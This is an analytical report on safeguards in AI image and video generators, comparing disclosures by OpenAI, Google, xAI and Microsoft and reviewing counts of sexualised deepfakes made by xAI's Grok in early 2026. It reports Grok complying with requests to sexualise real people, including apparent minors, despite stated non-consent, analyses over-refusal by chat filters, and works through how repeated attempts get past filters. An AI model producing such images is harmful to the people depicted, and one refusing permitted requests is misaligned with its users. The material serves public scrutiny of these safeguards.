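| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, February 2026 | Not described | None for images | No |
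| OpenAI, Images 2.0, April 2026 | Not described | Overall and by filter, with counts | No |
| Google DeepMind, Omni Flash, May 2026 | Not described | None | No |
| OpenAI, Images 2.5, September 2026 | Not described | By type of content, without counts | No |

OpenAI discloses far more than Google, but it keeps changing what it measures. The Images 2.0 card shows how much each layer of filtering caught, while the Images 2.5 card instead breaks results down by type of content. Readers can compare the two models only because OpenAI reran the older one on the newer test. The Sora 2 card reported over-refusal, but neither of these cards does, so readers cannot tell whether a model became safer by blocking more harmless requests. Neither card mentions outside red teaming, though OpenAI may have done some.

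Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) describes who did the testing but gives no safety results for pictures. It does compare the model's picture quality with that of models from OpenAI, xAI and others on nine measures. It refers readers to the card for Gemini 3 Flash, the text model on which it is built, for more detail on safety. The child-safety thresholds in that card are for a model that cannot generate images, so they are poor evidence about Gemini 3.1 Flash Image. The Omni Flash card, which Google published in May 2026, has even less detail. It omits the quality scores too, which Google promised to release when developers and business customers got access.

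Meta, Microsoft and xAI have released generators with less documentation than OpenAI has. When xAI added image generation to Grok in August 2024, using a model from the German company Black Forest Labs, it published no safety tests of the images. A year later it launched Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "spicy" mode for suggestive content. The model card xAI issued for Grok 4 that month reported tests of the chatbot's answers but not of its images. xAI had therefore published nothing that outsiders could use to judge its safeguards when mass misuse began in January 2026.

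Microsoft announced MAI-Image-1, the first image generator it had built entirely itself, in October 2025. The announcement gave the model's place on a public ranking of picture quality but no safety test results. Meta also gave no safety test results when it announced Vibes, a feed of AI videos that opened days before the Sora app. Meta had been more open about an earlier video model, Movie Gen, which it described in a long research paper in October 2024 without releasing it. Meta's chief product officer, Chris Cox, said the model was still too expensive and slow to be a product.

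### Learning from release

Under what OpenAI calls "iterative deployment," the company releases a product in stages, watches how people use it, and adjusts. One argument for this approach is scale. The first Sora's early users made about 500,000 requests in nine months. If each of the Sora app's million daily users made one video, they would produce twice as many in a day. Some forms of abuse are also so rare, or depend so much on current events, that no group of testers would find them. Finally, a company has to release a product to learn whether its early restrictions are needlessly tight.

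Critics object that when firms learn from problems after launch, the people harmed are often not the people using the product. Users accept the terms, but the people shown in their videos may have agreed to nothing. The consumer group Public Citizen made a version of this argument in November 2025, when it asked OpenAI to withdraw Sora 2 and accused it of rushing the app to market without adequate guardrails. Fixing a filter does not remove copies already made, and Gregory expected the damage to people's trust in what they see to outlast the app.

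Sora 2 offers evidence for both sides. The Cranston case is the best evidence for learning from release. OpenAI's rule against depicting living people who had not opted in failed in a way that its tests had missed, and the company responded within three weeks. But OpenAI heard about the failure from a famous actor with a union behind him. The app showed people the videos made with their likeness only if they had registered it, so it would not have alerted a private person who had never used Sora that the same thing had happened to them.

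The videos of King are weaker evidence that wide release is needed to discover misuse. OpenAI had decided to allow videos of famous dead people, and it did not need a million users to discover that people would put them in absurd scenes. Anyone reviewing the rules before launch could have asked what King's children would think. The published tests would not have prompted that question. OpenAI had named likeness as a central risk, but the only likeness result it reported concerned nudity.

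The invitation-based rollout was also much less cautious than it sounds. The app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had and rose to the top of Apple's chart. A trial with a few thousand ordinary users and no public feed would probably have revealed both problems, with much less harm to the people depicted. The artists who tested the first Sora could not have replaced such a trial, because professionals testing a creative tool have little reason to use it the way bored strangers posting to a feed would.

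If the public is to bear part of the burden, it has a fair claim to see the results. OpenAI justified allowing photos of family and friends by saying it was continuing to strengthen Sora's guardrails. Its post of 23 March gives no figures on how often people had misused Sora in the previous six months or how many of the resulting videos the filters had caught.

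## How image and video generators block misuse

In April 2026, ChatGPT's image generator first checked the text of each request. A monitor then examined the prompt again, along with any photo the user had uploaded, and checked the finished picture before the user saw it. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes this sequence and reports how many forbidden pictures the filters caught. Other safeguards act on the model during training or on the user's account afterwards. All these safeguards can let abuse through or block harmless content, and some are much more prone to one error than the other.

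### Training the model

A data filter removes some of the pictures and captions a developer has collected before a model trains on them. It relies on classifiers, programs that sort items into categories such as nudity or violence. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI used classifiers to reduce explicit material, including sexual content involving minors, and separate filters to reduce personal information. Google's *Veo*, a report on the video model Veo 3, describes removing unsafe captions and near-duplicate clips as well. A model that trains on the same clip many times may reproduce parts of it.

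If a training-data filter misses enough nudes, the model learns to draw them. Even a perfect filter would have a limited effect, because a model can combine things it learned separately. It can draw a politician in handcuffs after training on portraits of the politician and news photos of other people's arrests. Developers also can't simply leave people out of the data. Microsoft filters out sensitive images, but its *MAI Image 2.5 Data Card* also describes "special attention" to portraits and full-body shots, which help the model draw people accurately.

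Filtering training data too strictly can make an image generator worse for legitimate users. Stability AI applied a strict nudity filter to the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, and the filter also removed many ordinary photos of people. Users complained that the model drew bodies badly, and two weeks later the company released version 2.1 with a looser filter.

A developer can also train the model to answer a forbidden request with a harmless picture. Someone who asks for a gory battlefield might get a battlefield without the gore. OpenAI trained the "thinking" mode of Images 2.0 this way. In that mode, the model reasons about a request and can search the web before drawing. When OpenAI ran the same hostile prompts through both modes, the standard mode produced forbidden pictures 22.0% of the time and the thinking mode 6.7%.

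A model trained this way can leave the forbidden part in, or take out something the rules allow. The user may not notice the second error, because the model still produces a picture. A medical illustrator would notice a missing wound, but someone who asked for a satirical cartoon might just conclude that the model was bad at satire. OpenAI published no figures on how often its model softened requests it should have followed.

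### Checking the request

OpenAI described the prompt filter for Images 2.0 as a set of text classifiers that pass a request on or block it. By September 2026, it was using a large language model to check requests against its policies.

The words of a prompt don't fully determine what the output will look like. Google gives the example of a request for "a video of a civil conflict", which the model could fulfil with soldiers at a checkpoint or with extreme gore, even if the user wanted nothing objectionable. Google also notes that the caption "image of a pig" becomes abusive when someone pairs it with a video of a person from a marginalised group. Google therefore tested Veo with a classifier that judged the text and the video together. A filter that reads only text will miss such cases, and it may also block a leaflet on breast cancer because of the word "breast".

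In ChatGPT, the chat model can also decline to pass a request to the image generator. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers the image generator launched in March 2025, calls this the first line of defence. The chat model stopped some abuse but also refused many legitimate requests.

Uploaded photos go through separate checks. OpenAI used Safer, a tool from Thorn, to compare every upload with known child sexual abuse material. OpenAI rejected confirmed matches, reported them to NCMEC and banned the accounts that uploaded them. Matching produces few false alarms, but it can find only pictures already catalogued. OpenAI therefore also ran a Thorn classifier on uploads and generated images to look for new material.

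At launch, OpenAI did not allow users to edit realistic photos of children, so another classifier estimated whether a photo showed a child. OpenAI tested it on almost 4,000 pictures, including 1,113 realistic images of children. It caught 97% of those and missed about 33. Of all the pictures it flagged as showing a child, 80% did, and about 270 were false alarms. OpenAI had tuned it to label borderline cases as children, so some younger-looking adults would have been unable to edit their own photos.

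False alarms probably made up a larger share of the flags in real use than in the test, where more than a quarter of the pictures showed children. If children appeared in 5% of uploads and the classifier had the same error rates, about two-thirds of its flags would be wrong.

A photo and a prompt can each be harmless alone but abusive together. "Turn this into a police mugshot" is fine with a picture of a cartoon dog but not with a picture of the user's neighbour. OpenAI says its safeguards for Images 2.5 include analysing uploads and prompts together to catch malicious edits. The main weakness of this method is that it can't verify consent. The software can detect that a photo shows a woman and that the user wants her in a bikini, but it can't determine whether she is the user.

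### Checking the finished picture

OpenAI's output filter is a model trained to reason about the company's written content rules. For Sora 2, OpenAI scanned video frames, scene descriptions and audio transcripts, since a video can break the rules through speech alone.

Checking the output catches forbidden pictures that came from innocent-looking prompts. It costs more than checking a prompt, because the company has already paid to generate the picture. According to Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines*, business customers of Veo get an error message when a filter blocks their request, but may just receive fewer videos than they asked for when a filter blocks the output.

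An output filter has no information about who will receive a picture or what it will mean to them. In 2025 OpenAI conceded that people might use its generator to bully someone in ways only the target would recognise, and it relied on user reports for such cases. Missing context also causes false alarms, because a photo of an actor in stage blood can look exactly like a photo of an injury.

### Real people and repeat offenders

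Likeness rules govern whether, and within what limits, a generator may depict a person identified by name or face. With its older DALL-E models, OpenAI tried to block every image of a public figure. When it relaxed that rule in March 2025, it still tried to block realistic images of famous children. Google Cloud blocks realistic depictions of prominent people in Veo unless it has approved the customer's project for them. It treats videos of children similarly, with an additional setting for the customer. Two businesses using the same Google model can therefore have different guardrails.

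These rules work best for people a company can recognise. Private people are not on any list of celebrities, so the general rules on nudity, violence and harassment may be their only protection. Sora 2's consent rule, however, also covered private people. When a video included a real person, OpenAI applied additional classifiers for nudity, graphic violence and some kinds of fraud. The rules can also wrongly block requests involving people who look like a celebrity or share a celebrity's name.

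Google tested how well Veo 3 could fake real people and found that the version that animates a photo made "quite good" deepfakes. Google's *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025) reports that these deepfakes were worse than those from dedicated tools and that watermarks could partly reduce the risk.

Account suspension is the only one of these measures that targets the user rather than the image or video. Firms can warn, restrict or ban a user based on a history of blocked requests, matches with known abuse material and complaints from others. One blocked prompt is weak evidence of bad intent, but forty similar ones are much stronger evidence. For Sora 2, OpenAI used software and human reviewers to find patterns of misuse, told users about any penalty and let them respond.

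Suspension often comes late, possibly after the user has the picture, and a banned user can try to open another account. A wrongful ban also does more damage than a wrongly blocked prompt, because it can cut someone off from everything they use the account for. OpenAI's cards for the 2025 image generator, Sora 2, Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 don't report how many accounts the company suspended or how many attempts users made before suspension.

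### How OpenAI's filters missed 27 pictures

OpenAI tested the standard mode of Images 2.0 with 3,112 prompts written to produce forbidden pictures in every category the company tracks. A grading model with a high reasoning setting judged each picture ten times, and the consensus of its judgements classed 685 pictures as forbidden. OpenAI then measured how many of these the prompt filter and the output filter would each have caught alone.

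The output filter caught 598 (87.3%) and the prompt filter caught 529 (77.2%), including 60 that the output filter missed. The other figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Prompt filter caught | Prompt filter missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter caught | 469 | 129 | 598 |
| Output filter missed | 60 | 27 | 87 |
| Total | 529 | 156 | 685 |

Together the filters caught 658 (598 + 60) of the 685 forbidden pictures, a combined recall of 96.1%. The other 27 would have reached the user. They made up 3.9% of the forbidden pictures but 0.87% of the 3,112 prompts, because most of the hostile prompts did not produce a forbidden picture.

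The two filters missed the same pictures more often than chance would predict. The output filter missed 12.7% of the forbidden pictures and the prompt filter missed 22.8%. If their mistakes were independent, both filters would have missed about 20 pictures (2.9%), for a combined recall of 97.1%. Instead, both missed 27. The prompt filter caught 78% of the pictures that the output filter caught, but only 69% of those that the output filter missed.

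The most likely explanation is that some requests are hard for any filter, for instance because they are borderline or because the harm depends on context. The same company also built both filters to enforce the same policies, so both could miss whatever a policy fails to cover. But the difference is only seven pictures. By a standard statistical test, a difference at least that large would occur roughly one time in twenty if the filters were independent, so luck may account for some of it.

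In thinking mode, the two filters came closer to working independently. Together they caught 87.5% of forbidden pictures, compared with the 88.0% expected if they were fully independent. The filters also overlapped with the model's own training. OpenAI generated 6,944 pictures in this mode, running the prompts more than once because forbidden results were rare. It found 464 forbidden pictures, of which the filters missed 58.

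Training had reduced the rate of forbidden pictures by about 70%, yet the share of attempts in which one got past the filters barely changed, from 0.87% to 0.84%. It would have fallen to about 0.26% if the filters had kept their 96.1% recall. The model had probably learned to redirect the more blatant requests, most of which the filters would have stopped anyway, and the pictures that remained were harder to catch. Recall can therefore be lower in thinking mode without the filters having become worse, and a company can't estimate the benefit of a new safeguard by multiplying success rates.

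All of these figures depend on the grading model. If it misses a type of abuse that the filters also miss, the test counts those pictures as safe, and the true recall is lower than 96.1%. If the grading model is too strict, some of the 27 pictures may have been harmless.

### What happens when someone keeps trying

If every attempt has the same probability p of producing a forbidden picture and attempts are independent, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 0.87%, that is about 8% after 10 attempts, 50% after 80 and 58% after 100. Halving p would only double the number of attempts needed for a 50% chance, from about 80 to about 160.

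Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be wrong in either direction. A user who resubmits the same words will often get the same result from the prompt filter. In the extreme case, 27 of OpenAI's 3,112 prompts would always get through and the other 3,085 never would. The average leak rate would still be 0.87%, but repeating one of the 3,085 a thousand times would produce nothing. Actual results are less extreme because the generator draws a somewhat different picture each time. Still, whenever some prompts are more likely to succeed than others, repeating one prompt unchanged works less well on average than the formula suggests.

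Suspending the user before the eightieth attempt reduces the chance further. Learning from refusals increases it, because a user who changes the request after each one may have a much better chance on later attempts than on earlier ones. People can also share what worked, so that the next person succeeds on the first try until the company fixes the gap. The 50% figure is best read as an illustration of how a small chance per attempt adds up, not as a forecast for any particular user.

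The average number of leaks is easier to predict because it doesn't depend on whether attempts are independent. If users sent 100,000 requests with the same average chance of success as OpenAI's test prompts, an average of about 870 forbidden pictures would get through.

### The trade between recall and over-refusal

Some allowed pictures get the same filter score as some forbidden ones, so lowering the threshold to block more forbidden pictures also blocks more allowed ones. If a horror film poster and a photo of a real killing both score 60 out of 100, any threshold that blocks one blocks the other. Only a filter that better separates such pictures can both miss fewer forbidden ones and block fewer allowed ones.

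OpenAI measured a similar trade-off in March 2025, when it tested its image generator with and without refusals by the chat model. The tests used conversations from human red teamers, conversations generated by software, and prompts meant to resemble real use. The scores for wrongly refused requests in this table are 100% minus OpenAI's published scores.

| Test set | No forbidden image, filters only | No forbidden image, with chat refusals | Wrongly refused, filters only | Wrongly refused, with chat refusals |
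|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human red teamers | 95.5% | 97.1% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Automated red teaming | 96.9% | 97.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Prompts resembling real use | 92.9% | 93.2% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

In the red teamers' conversations, chat refusals prevented 16 more forbidden images per 1,000 hostile requests but wrongly blocked 85 more requests per 1,000 allowed ones. Wrongful refusals rose more for violent, abusive or hateful images, from 8.3% to 20.5%, while the share of tests without a forbidden image rose from 91.4% to 95.2%.

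Over-refusal was much rarer on prompts resembling real use, presumably because most ordinary requests don't come close to breaking a rule. But ordinary requests are so numerous that a small error rate still affects many people. If one request in a thousand were forbidden, the figures for realistic prompts imply that chat refusals would prevent about three more forbidden pictures per million requests and wrongly refuse about 3,000 more allowed requests. The published scores are rounded, so these numbers are rough, and the true share of forbidden requests is unknown.

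Whether 3,000 refusals are too many depends on what the three pictures show. A refused film poster is a nuisance, but a fake nude of a classmate can do lasting harm, so it makes little sense to accept the same trade-off for every category. OpenAI accepted many false alarms to avoid editing photos of children. Sora 2 also had stricter thresholds for users who might be under 18 and for videos made from uploads that seemed to show a minor.

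For Sora 2, OpenAI reported recall and over-refusal by category. It ran thousands of red-team prompts through a version of the model that would comply with any request, then tested whether the safeguards caught the forbidden results. Over-refusal is again 100% minus OpenAI's score.

| Category, Sora 2 | Recall | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity or sexual content, without a real person's likeness | 96.04% | 3.80% |
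| Adult nudity or sexual content, with a real person's likeness | 98.40% | 2.40% |
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 5.40% |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 3.00% |
| Forbidden political persuasion | 95.52% | 1.33% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 0.89% |

Self-harm has both the highest recall and the highest over-refusal, as one would expect if OpenAI set a strict threshold there. The two nudity categories don't fit that pattern, because the filters caught more forbidden videos and blocked fewer allowed ones when a real person's likeness was involved. The rule may be easier to apply in that case, or the test prompts may have been easier. The tradeoff between recall and over-refusal applies to a single filter on a single set of requests, so comparing categories reveals little about it.

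OpenAI did not say how many prompts it tested in each category, so the 99.70% recall for self-harm could rest on a large sample or a fairly small one. Recall is the share of forbidden videos that the filters caught, so 95.10% for violence means about one in 20 forbidden violent videos in the test got past them. How often a user would get one also depends on how often the model makes such videos.

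Outside the companies, the evidence on over-refusal is mostly complaints. In *Nano Banana Pro*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user in the lingerie and sleepwear trade said they had used the tool to reduce the need for photo shoots until it began rejecting neutral product pictures of swimwear and even everyday clothes. One complaint can't show how common the problem is, but it does show that a strict rule on nudity can affect businesses that sell underwear.

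### Comparing Images 2.5 with its predecessor

In September 2026 OpenAI tested two new models, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst and GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, against Images 2.0. Sunburst would have shown users an unsafe picture for 1.09% of the hostile prompts, Flare for 1.41% and Images 2.0 for 1.64%. None of the differences in unsafe pictures shown was statistically significant, either overall or in any category.

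OpenAI ran all three models on the same prompts and used a test that counts only the prompts on which two models gave different results. With so few unsafe pictures, there were few such prompts. The percentages for sexual content fit a set of 193 prompts, on which Sunburst would have shown one unsafe picture, Flare two and Images 2.0 four. The new models may well be safer, but a difference of two or three pictures is too small to show it.

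The headline rates in the April and September cards are not comparable because OpenAI changed the test. The leak rate for Images 2.0 was 0.87% in April and 1.64% in September. Sunburst, the newer model, had a rate of 1.09% in September, so comparing it with the April rate for Images 2.0 would wrongly suggest that Sunburst was worse.

The safeguards work differently for different subjects. For sexual prompts, Sunburst produced a safe picture only 10.4% of the time, and the safeguards blocked 89.1%. For political prompts, 90.4% of the results were safe pictures, and the safeguards blocked 9.2%. Protection against sexual images therefore depends almost entirely on blocking. With political prompts, the model may have toned down the requests, or OpenAI's rules may have allowed most of the pictures. If the rules explain the result, an outside tester with a stricter definition of election disinformation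 could find many more failures in the same pictures. OpenAI warns that the automated labels may contain errors.

### What other companies publish

Google's model cards for its image generators name similar layers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) both list data filtering, training on human feedback and safety filters in the product. Neither gives a figure for how much any of these catches.

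The Veo 3 report comes closest to giving a result. It says that safeguards "effectively reduced content safety violations" on prompts designed to produce violence, hate and sexual content. That could mean a fall from 50% to 40% or a fall to zero. Google's published documents on these models don't show whether its filters are better or worse than OpenAI's.

xAI appears to have published no filter results for Grok Imagine 1.0, which it launched in early February 2026. eWeek's *xAI Launches Grok Imagine 1.0 Video Generator Amid Ongoing Safety Controversies* (2026) describes the release as a leap in capability that arrived in the middle of a controversy.

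Microsoft now documents its safety work in more detail than it did for its first image model. Microsoft AI's *MAI Image 2 Model Card* describes a safety evaluation that focused on the safeguards in the finished products and involved the company's own red team. The *MAI Image 2.6 Model Card* lists filters on both prompts and outputs, but warns that, despite such measures, image generators are "assumed to be able to produce harmful or unexpected content". It includes nudity and depictions of public figures among the common risks.

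## Tests with sexual and violent images

Outsiders could count many of the failures of Grok's filters because the @Grok account on X posted pictures publicly, in the threads where users requested them. People could also use Grok privately, in a chat window inside X or on Grok's own app and website, but nearly all the counts from the winter of 2025–26 cover only the public account.

### From the edit button to the January restrictions

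After investigating X and xAI, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada published a history of the feature in *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (June 2026), based partly on what the companies said. According to that history, the @Grok account could create pictures from March 2025 and edit them about a month later. In July xAI gave it a new model, Grok Imagine, which better preserved a person's face in an edited picture. On 23 and 24 December xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those posted by other people. The button took users to Grok's website, where they could alter the picture and then download it or post it on X.

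Complaints followed within days. On 28 December the @Grok account posted an apology for a picture of two girls, estimated to be 12 to 16 years old, in sexualised clothing. X and xAI told the Commissioner that they began investigating the same day.

On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the *New York Times* article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that @Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. The edit button had been available for most of those earlier nine days, so it can't explain the fourteenfold jump by itself. Musk's post and the ease of copying other users' public requests probably mattered more.

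*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that Reuters counted 102 attempts in a ten-minute period on 2 January to have Grok put people in bikinis. Grok fully complied in at least 21 cases, according to the Reuters story published by Aaj TV as *Elon Musk’s Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women*. Grok later posted an admission of "lapses in safeguards" and a promise to fix them urgently.

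X and xAI then restricted the tool in two stages. On 8 January they stopped non-paying users from generating images through @Grok, which Grok announced the next day. On 14 January X's safety team said it had taken measures to stop the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis, even for paying users. Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, quotes a further promise to block all users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing wherever that is illegal. This second block covered the Grok account and the chat window inside X, but the statement did not name the countries.

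The Privacy Commissioner faulted the companies for taking more than ten days to introduce technical measures after starting their crisis protocol on 28 December. Conger and colleagues counted 4.4 million images in a period that fell almost entirely within that delay.

### Counting the sexualised images

The earliest large count came from AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates online platforms. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) analysed 20,000 images, collected without regard to content, that @Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. A Google model classed 53% of them as showing people in minimal clothing, such as underwear or bikinis, and most of those people as women. A manual check of 100 images confirmed these proportions.

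The Google model also judged that 2% of the images, or about 400, showed someone aged 18 or younger. This figure covers all such images, whether or not they were sexualised. A manual search of the 400 found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal attire. Some of the pictures showed children under five.

Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) calls them all requests, but only about a quarter or somewhat more asked for an image. Of the 50,000 posts, 95.3% were replies, and in 97.5% of those replies the person summoning Grok had not written the original post. This suggests that many people were altering other people's photos without permission, but the figures can't show how many because they also include people who asked Grok a question about someone else's post.

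Conger and colleagues used a larger collection of images and a narrower category. They ran two AI models over 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. From this they estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images (41%) were sexualised pictures of women.

The highest estimate came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online hate and disinformation. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the images Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, CCDH classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised. It applied that share to a total of 4.6 million images and estimated that 3,002,712 were sexualised. The sample included 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children,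 and CCDH estimated that there were more than 23,000 such images overall.

The 65% figure has a margin of error of less than one percentage point for a random sample of that size. The estimate for children is less certain because it is based on only 101 pictures. Its margin of error runs from roughly 19,000 to 28,000, without accounting for mistakes in judging age from a picture.

CCDH's total depends far more on its definition of "sexualised" than on sampling error. It counted a picture as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. This definition is wider than non-consensual intimate imagery, and AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) notes that CCDH did not say how many of the images were made without the consent of the people in them. Musk's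 bikini picture would fit the definition, as would a swimsuit picture that a user requested of herself. Many of the images may also show the same people, so the three million total is not a count of victims.

Other counts differ widely for similar reasons. Copyleaks, a company that sells AI detection, found roughly one non-consensual sexualised image a minute in the posts it observed on 31 December, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. CCDH's estimate averages about 190 sexualised images a minute over 11 days. Copyleaks called its figure conservative, and it counted only non-consensual images on a single day near the start of the surge.

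Genevieve Oh, an independent deepfake researcher, examined a full day of @Grok's posts in early January. She found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). These made up 85% of the account's images, according to *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026). Together, the figures imply that the account posted about 190,000 images in total that day, well under half the daily average that Conger and colleagues found. Oh may have picked a quiet day or missed some posts.

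### Whether users had to trick the filters

X and xAI told the Privacy Commissioner that "adversarial users" had deliberately circumvented their safeguards. Some users certainly did, but AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) concludes that nobody needed to, because Grok complied with simple, direct requests. The copied wording in CIR's sample, where 98% of the requests about women were sexualised, also suggests that circumvention was unnecessary.

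This matters because a company has more reason to be surprised by an ingenious attack than by a plain request. Two state attorneys general who sued several of Musk's companies in November 2026 allege that Grok had a mode built to produce nudity, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). The companies told the Commissioner they had never intended Grok to generate sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people.

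xAI's own risk assessment had considered sexual exploitation and blackmail. It rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes a "low" risk, given the safeguards in place, and did not consider that large numbers of users might make them at once. Nor did xAI assess the @Grok account separately. It reasoned that the account merely combined two existing services, image generation and posting on X. The Commissioner disagreed, since a picture from @Grok goes straight to everyone who can read the thread.

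### What changed on the public account

The January restrictions are close to a natural experiment, because researchers had counted the public account's images beforehand and could count again afterwards. Limiting access to paying users should reduce the number of images, and blocking sexualised edits should also reduce the share that are sexualised.

AI Forensics found people in minimal attire in about half of @Grok's images in late December and in fewer than 10% by 13 and 14 January. Verified users made 22% of the images before the limit and virtually all of them afterwards. If they had kept making the same pictures at the same rate, the limit would have cut the number of images by 78%, but roughly half would still have shown people in minimal attire.

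The drop came before X announced its block on 14 January, possibly because xAI had quietly begun blocking such requests earlier. xAI told the Commissioner that it introduced a block on the @Grok account on 8 January, the same day as the limit to paying users. Because both changes came at once, their effects can't be separated using the before-and-after figures. Paying users may also have become more cautious once the abuse was in the news. But some had taken part in it before the limit. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, told Nolan that many of the accounts targeting her already had verified status.

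X told the Commissioner in March 2026 that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. AI Forensics' figures would imply a much larger fall, of about 96%, in pictures of people in minimal attire if verified users had kept making as many images as before. The two estimates may not cover the same pictures, and the Commissioner complained that X had not made clear what total it had halved.

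Some abuse continued after the restrictions. Conger and colleagues found that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis after mid-January but still produced milder edits of women. The restrictions also did not remove existing images. South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X on 15 January.

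### The public account in February and March

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) is the most careful measurement of what remained. From 19 February to 27 March 2026, the three researchers at Delft University of Technology repeatedly collected the newest public replies from @Grok. They gathered 2 million conversations, of which 50,041 included a Grok image that they could still retrieve and analyse.

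An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as cases in which the user asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok complied. A human reviewer then checked every flagged conversation and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations with an image. The share is 2.94% without the 57 confirmed cases in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture.

The reviewer rejected 42% of what the model had flagged, which is a reason for caution about counts that rely mainly on software. This probably matters less for the January studies, since recognising a bikini is easier than judging whether a request sexualises a real person. The model could also have missed cases. In a test on 200 conversations, it found over 98% of the requests for sexualised images, but it had already flagged half of those conversations. If it missed even one case in every 100 conversations it cleared, the full collection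 would contain about 470 more cases and the share would rise from 3% to 4%.

| Count | Period | Material | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | 20,000 images | People in minimal attire | 53% of images |
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | 525,000 images | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | 20,000 images | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |
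| AI Forensics | 13–14 January | Sample of images | People in minimal attire | Under 10% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February–27 March | 50,041 conversations with images | Requests to sexualise a real person that Grok fulfilled | About 3% of conversations |

The CCDH and Delft figures measure different things, so they do not show that abuse fell from 65% to 3%. CCDH counts a swimsuit picture no matter who asked for it, while the Delft study by Fontana and colleagues counts only explicit requests to sexualise a real person. The Delft researchers have no comparable figures from before the restrictions and say they cannot tell whether the rate rose or fell. Their 3% is also a share of conversations in which Grok made an image, so it does not measure how often Grok refused.

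The researchers' data show the abuse continued throughout the five weeks. The daily share was usually in the low single digits and once exceeded 6%. Confirmed cases averaged 41 a day, which is a minimum for public abuse because they collected only some of @Grok's conversations.

A few people produced many of the confirmed cases. Of the 839 users involved, the nine most active accounted for a fifth of the cases, or about 34 each. By then only paying subscribers were supposed to be able to make images through the account. CIR had argued in January that a subscription makes abusers easier to trace and ban, but Henry Ajder, a British deepfakes expert, told Nolan that false details and temporary payment methods are easy to use. Still, nine accounts with that many public cases should not have been hard to notice. X told the Commissioner that it suspended people for repeated violations, but it seems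 to have suspended these accounts late, if at all.

Most of the people in the pictures were not celebrities. Fontana and colleagues classed 23% of targets as private individuals, although their software's classification of a person's public role matched that of human reviewers only about half the time. About 81% of targets presented as women.

### What the private chatbot still produced

The 14 January announcement did not cover all of Grok. Conger and colleagues reported that people could still generate sexual content privately on Grok's app and website, and PBS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images* reported the same of the standalone app that week. AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the great majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, some of it involving people who might have been minors. The material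 was far more explicit than what @Grok had posted on X.

The evidence doesn't establish that the abuse moved from the public account to the private app. At least some of the private abuse predated the restrictions, since AI Forensics had helped expose pornographic content on Grok's website on 7 January. Showing that the abuse moved would require figures on private use before and after the restrictions, but xAI told the Privacy Commissioner that it had no reliable way to count harmful deepfakes on standalone Grok.

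Nine Reuters reporters tested whether the chatbot would still comply. They used fully clothed photos of themselves and each other, and asked Grok to put the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. In invented scenarios, they told the chatbot that the photos showed friends, colleagues or strangers who had not consented. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* carries the results:

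| Dates in January 2026 | Prompts | Grok produced sexualised images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the first 45 cases, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17, they had said they would use the images to degrade the person. Grok therefore complied even when the user had given it the information about consent that a filter normally lacks.

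The lower rate in the second batch may be an improvement, but with so few prompts it could also be chance. X and xAI did not tell Reuters whether they had changed anything between the batches. Grok failed to comply 24 times across both batches, but only seven of those responses described the request as inappropriate. In other cases it gave no answer, a generic error or pictures of different, apparently invented people. Some of these may have been technical failures rather than refusals.

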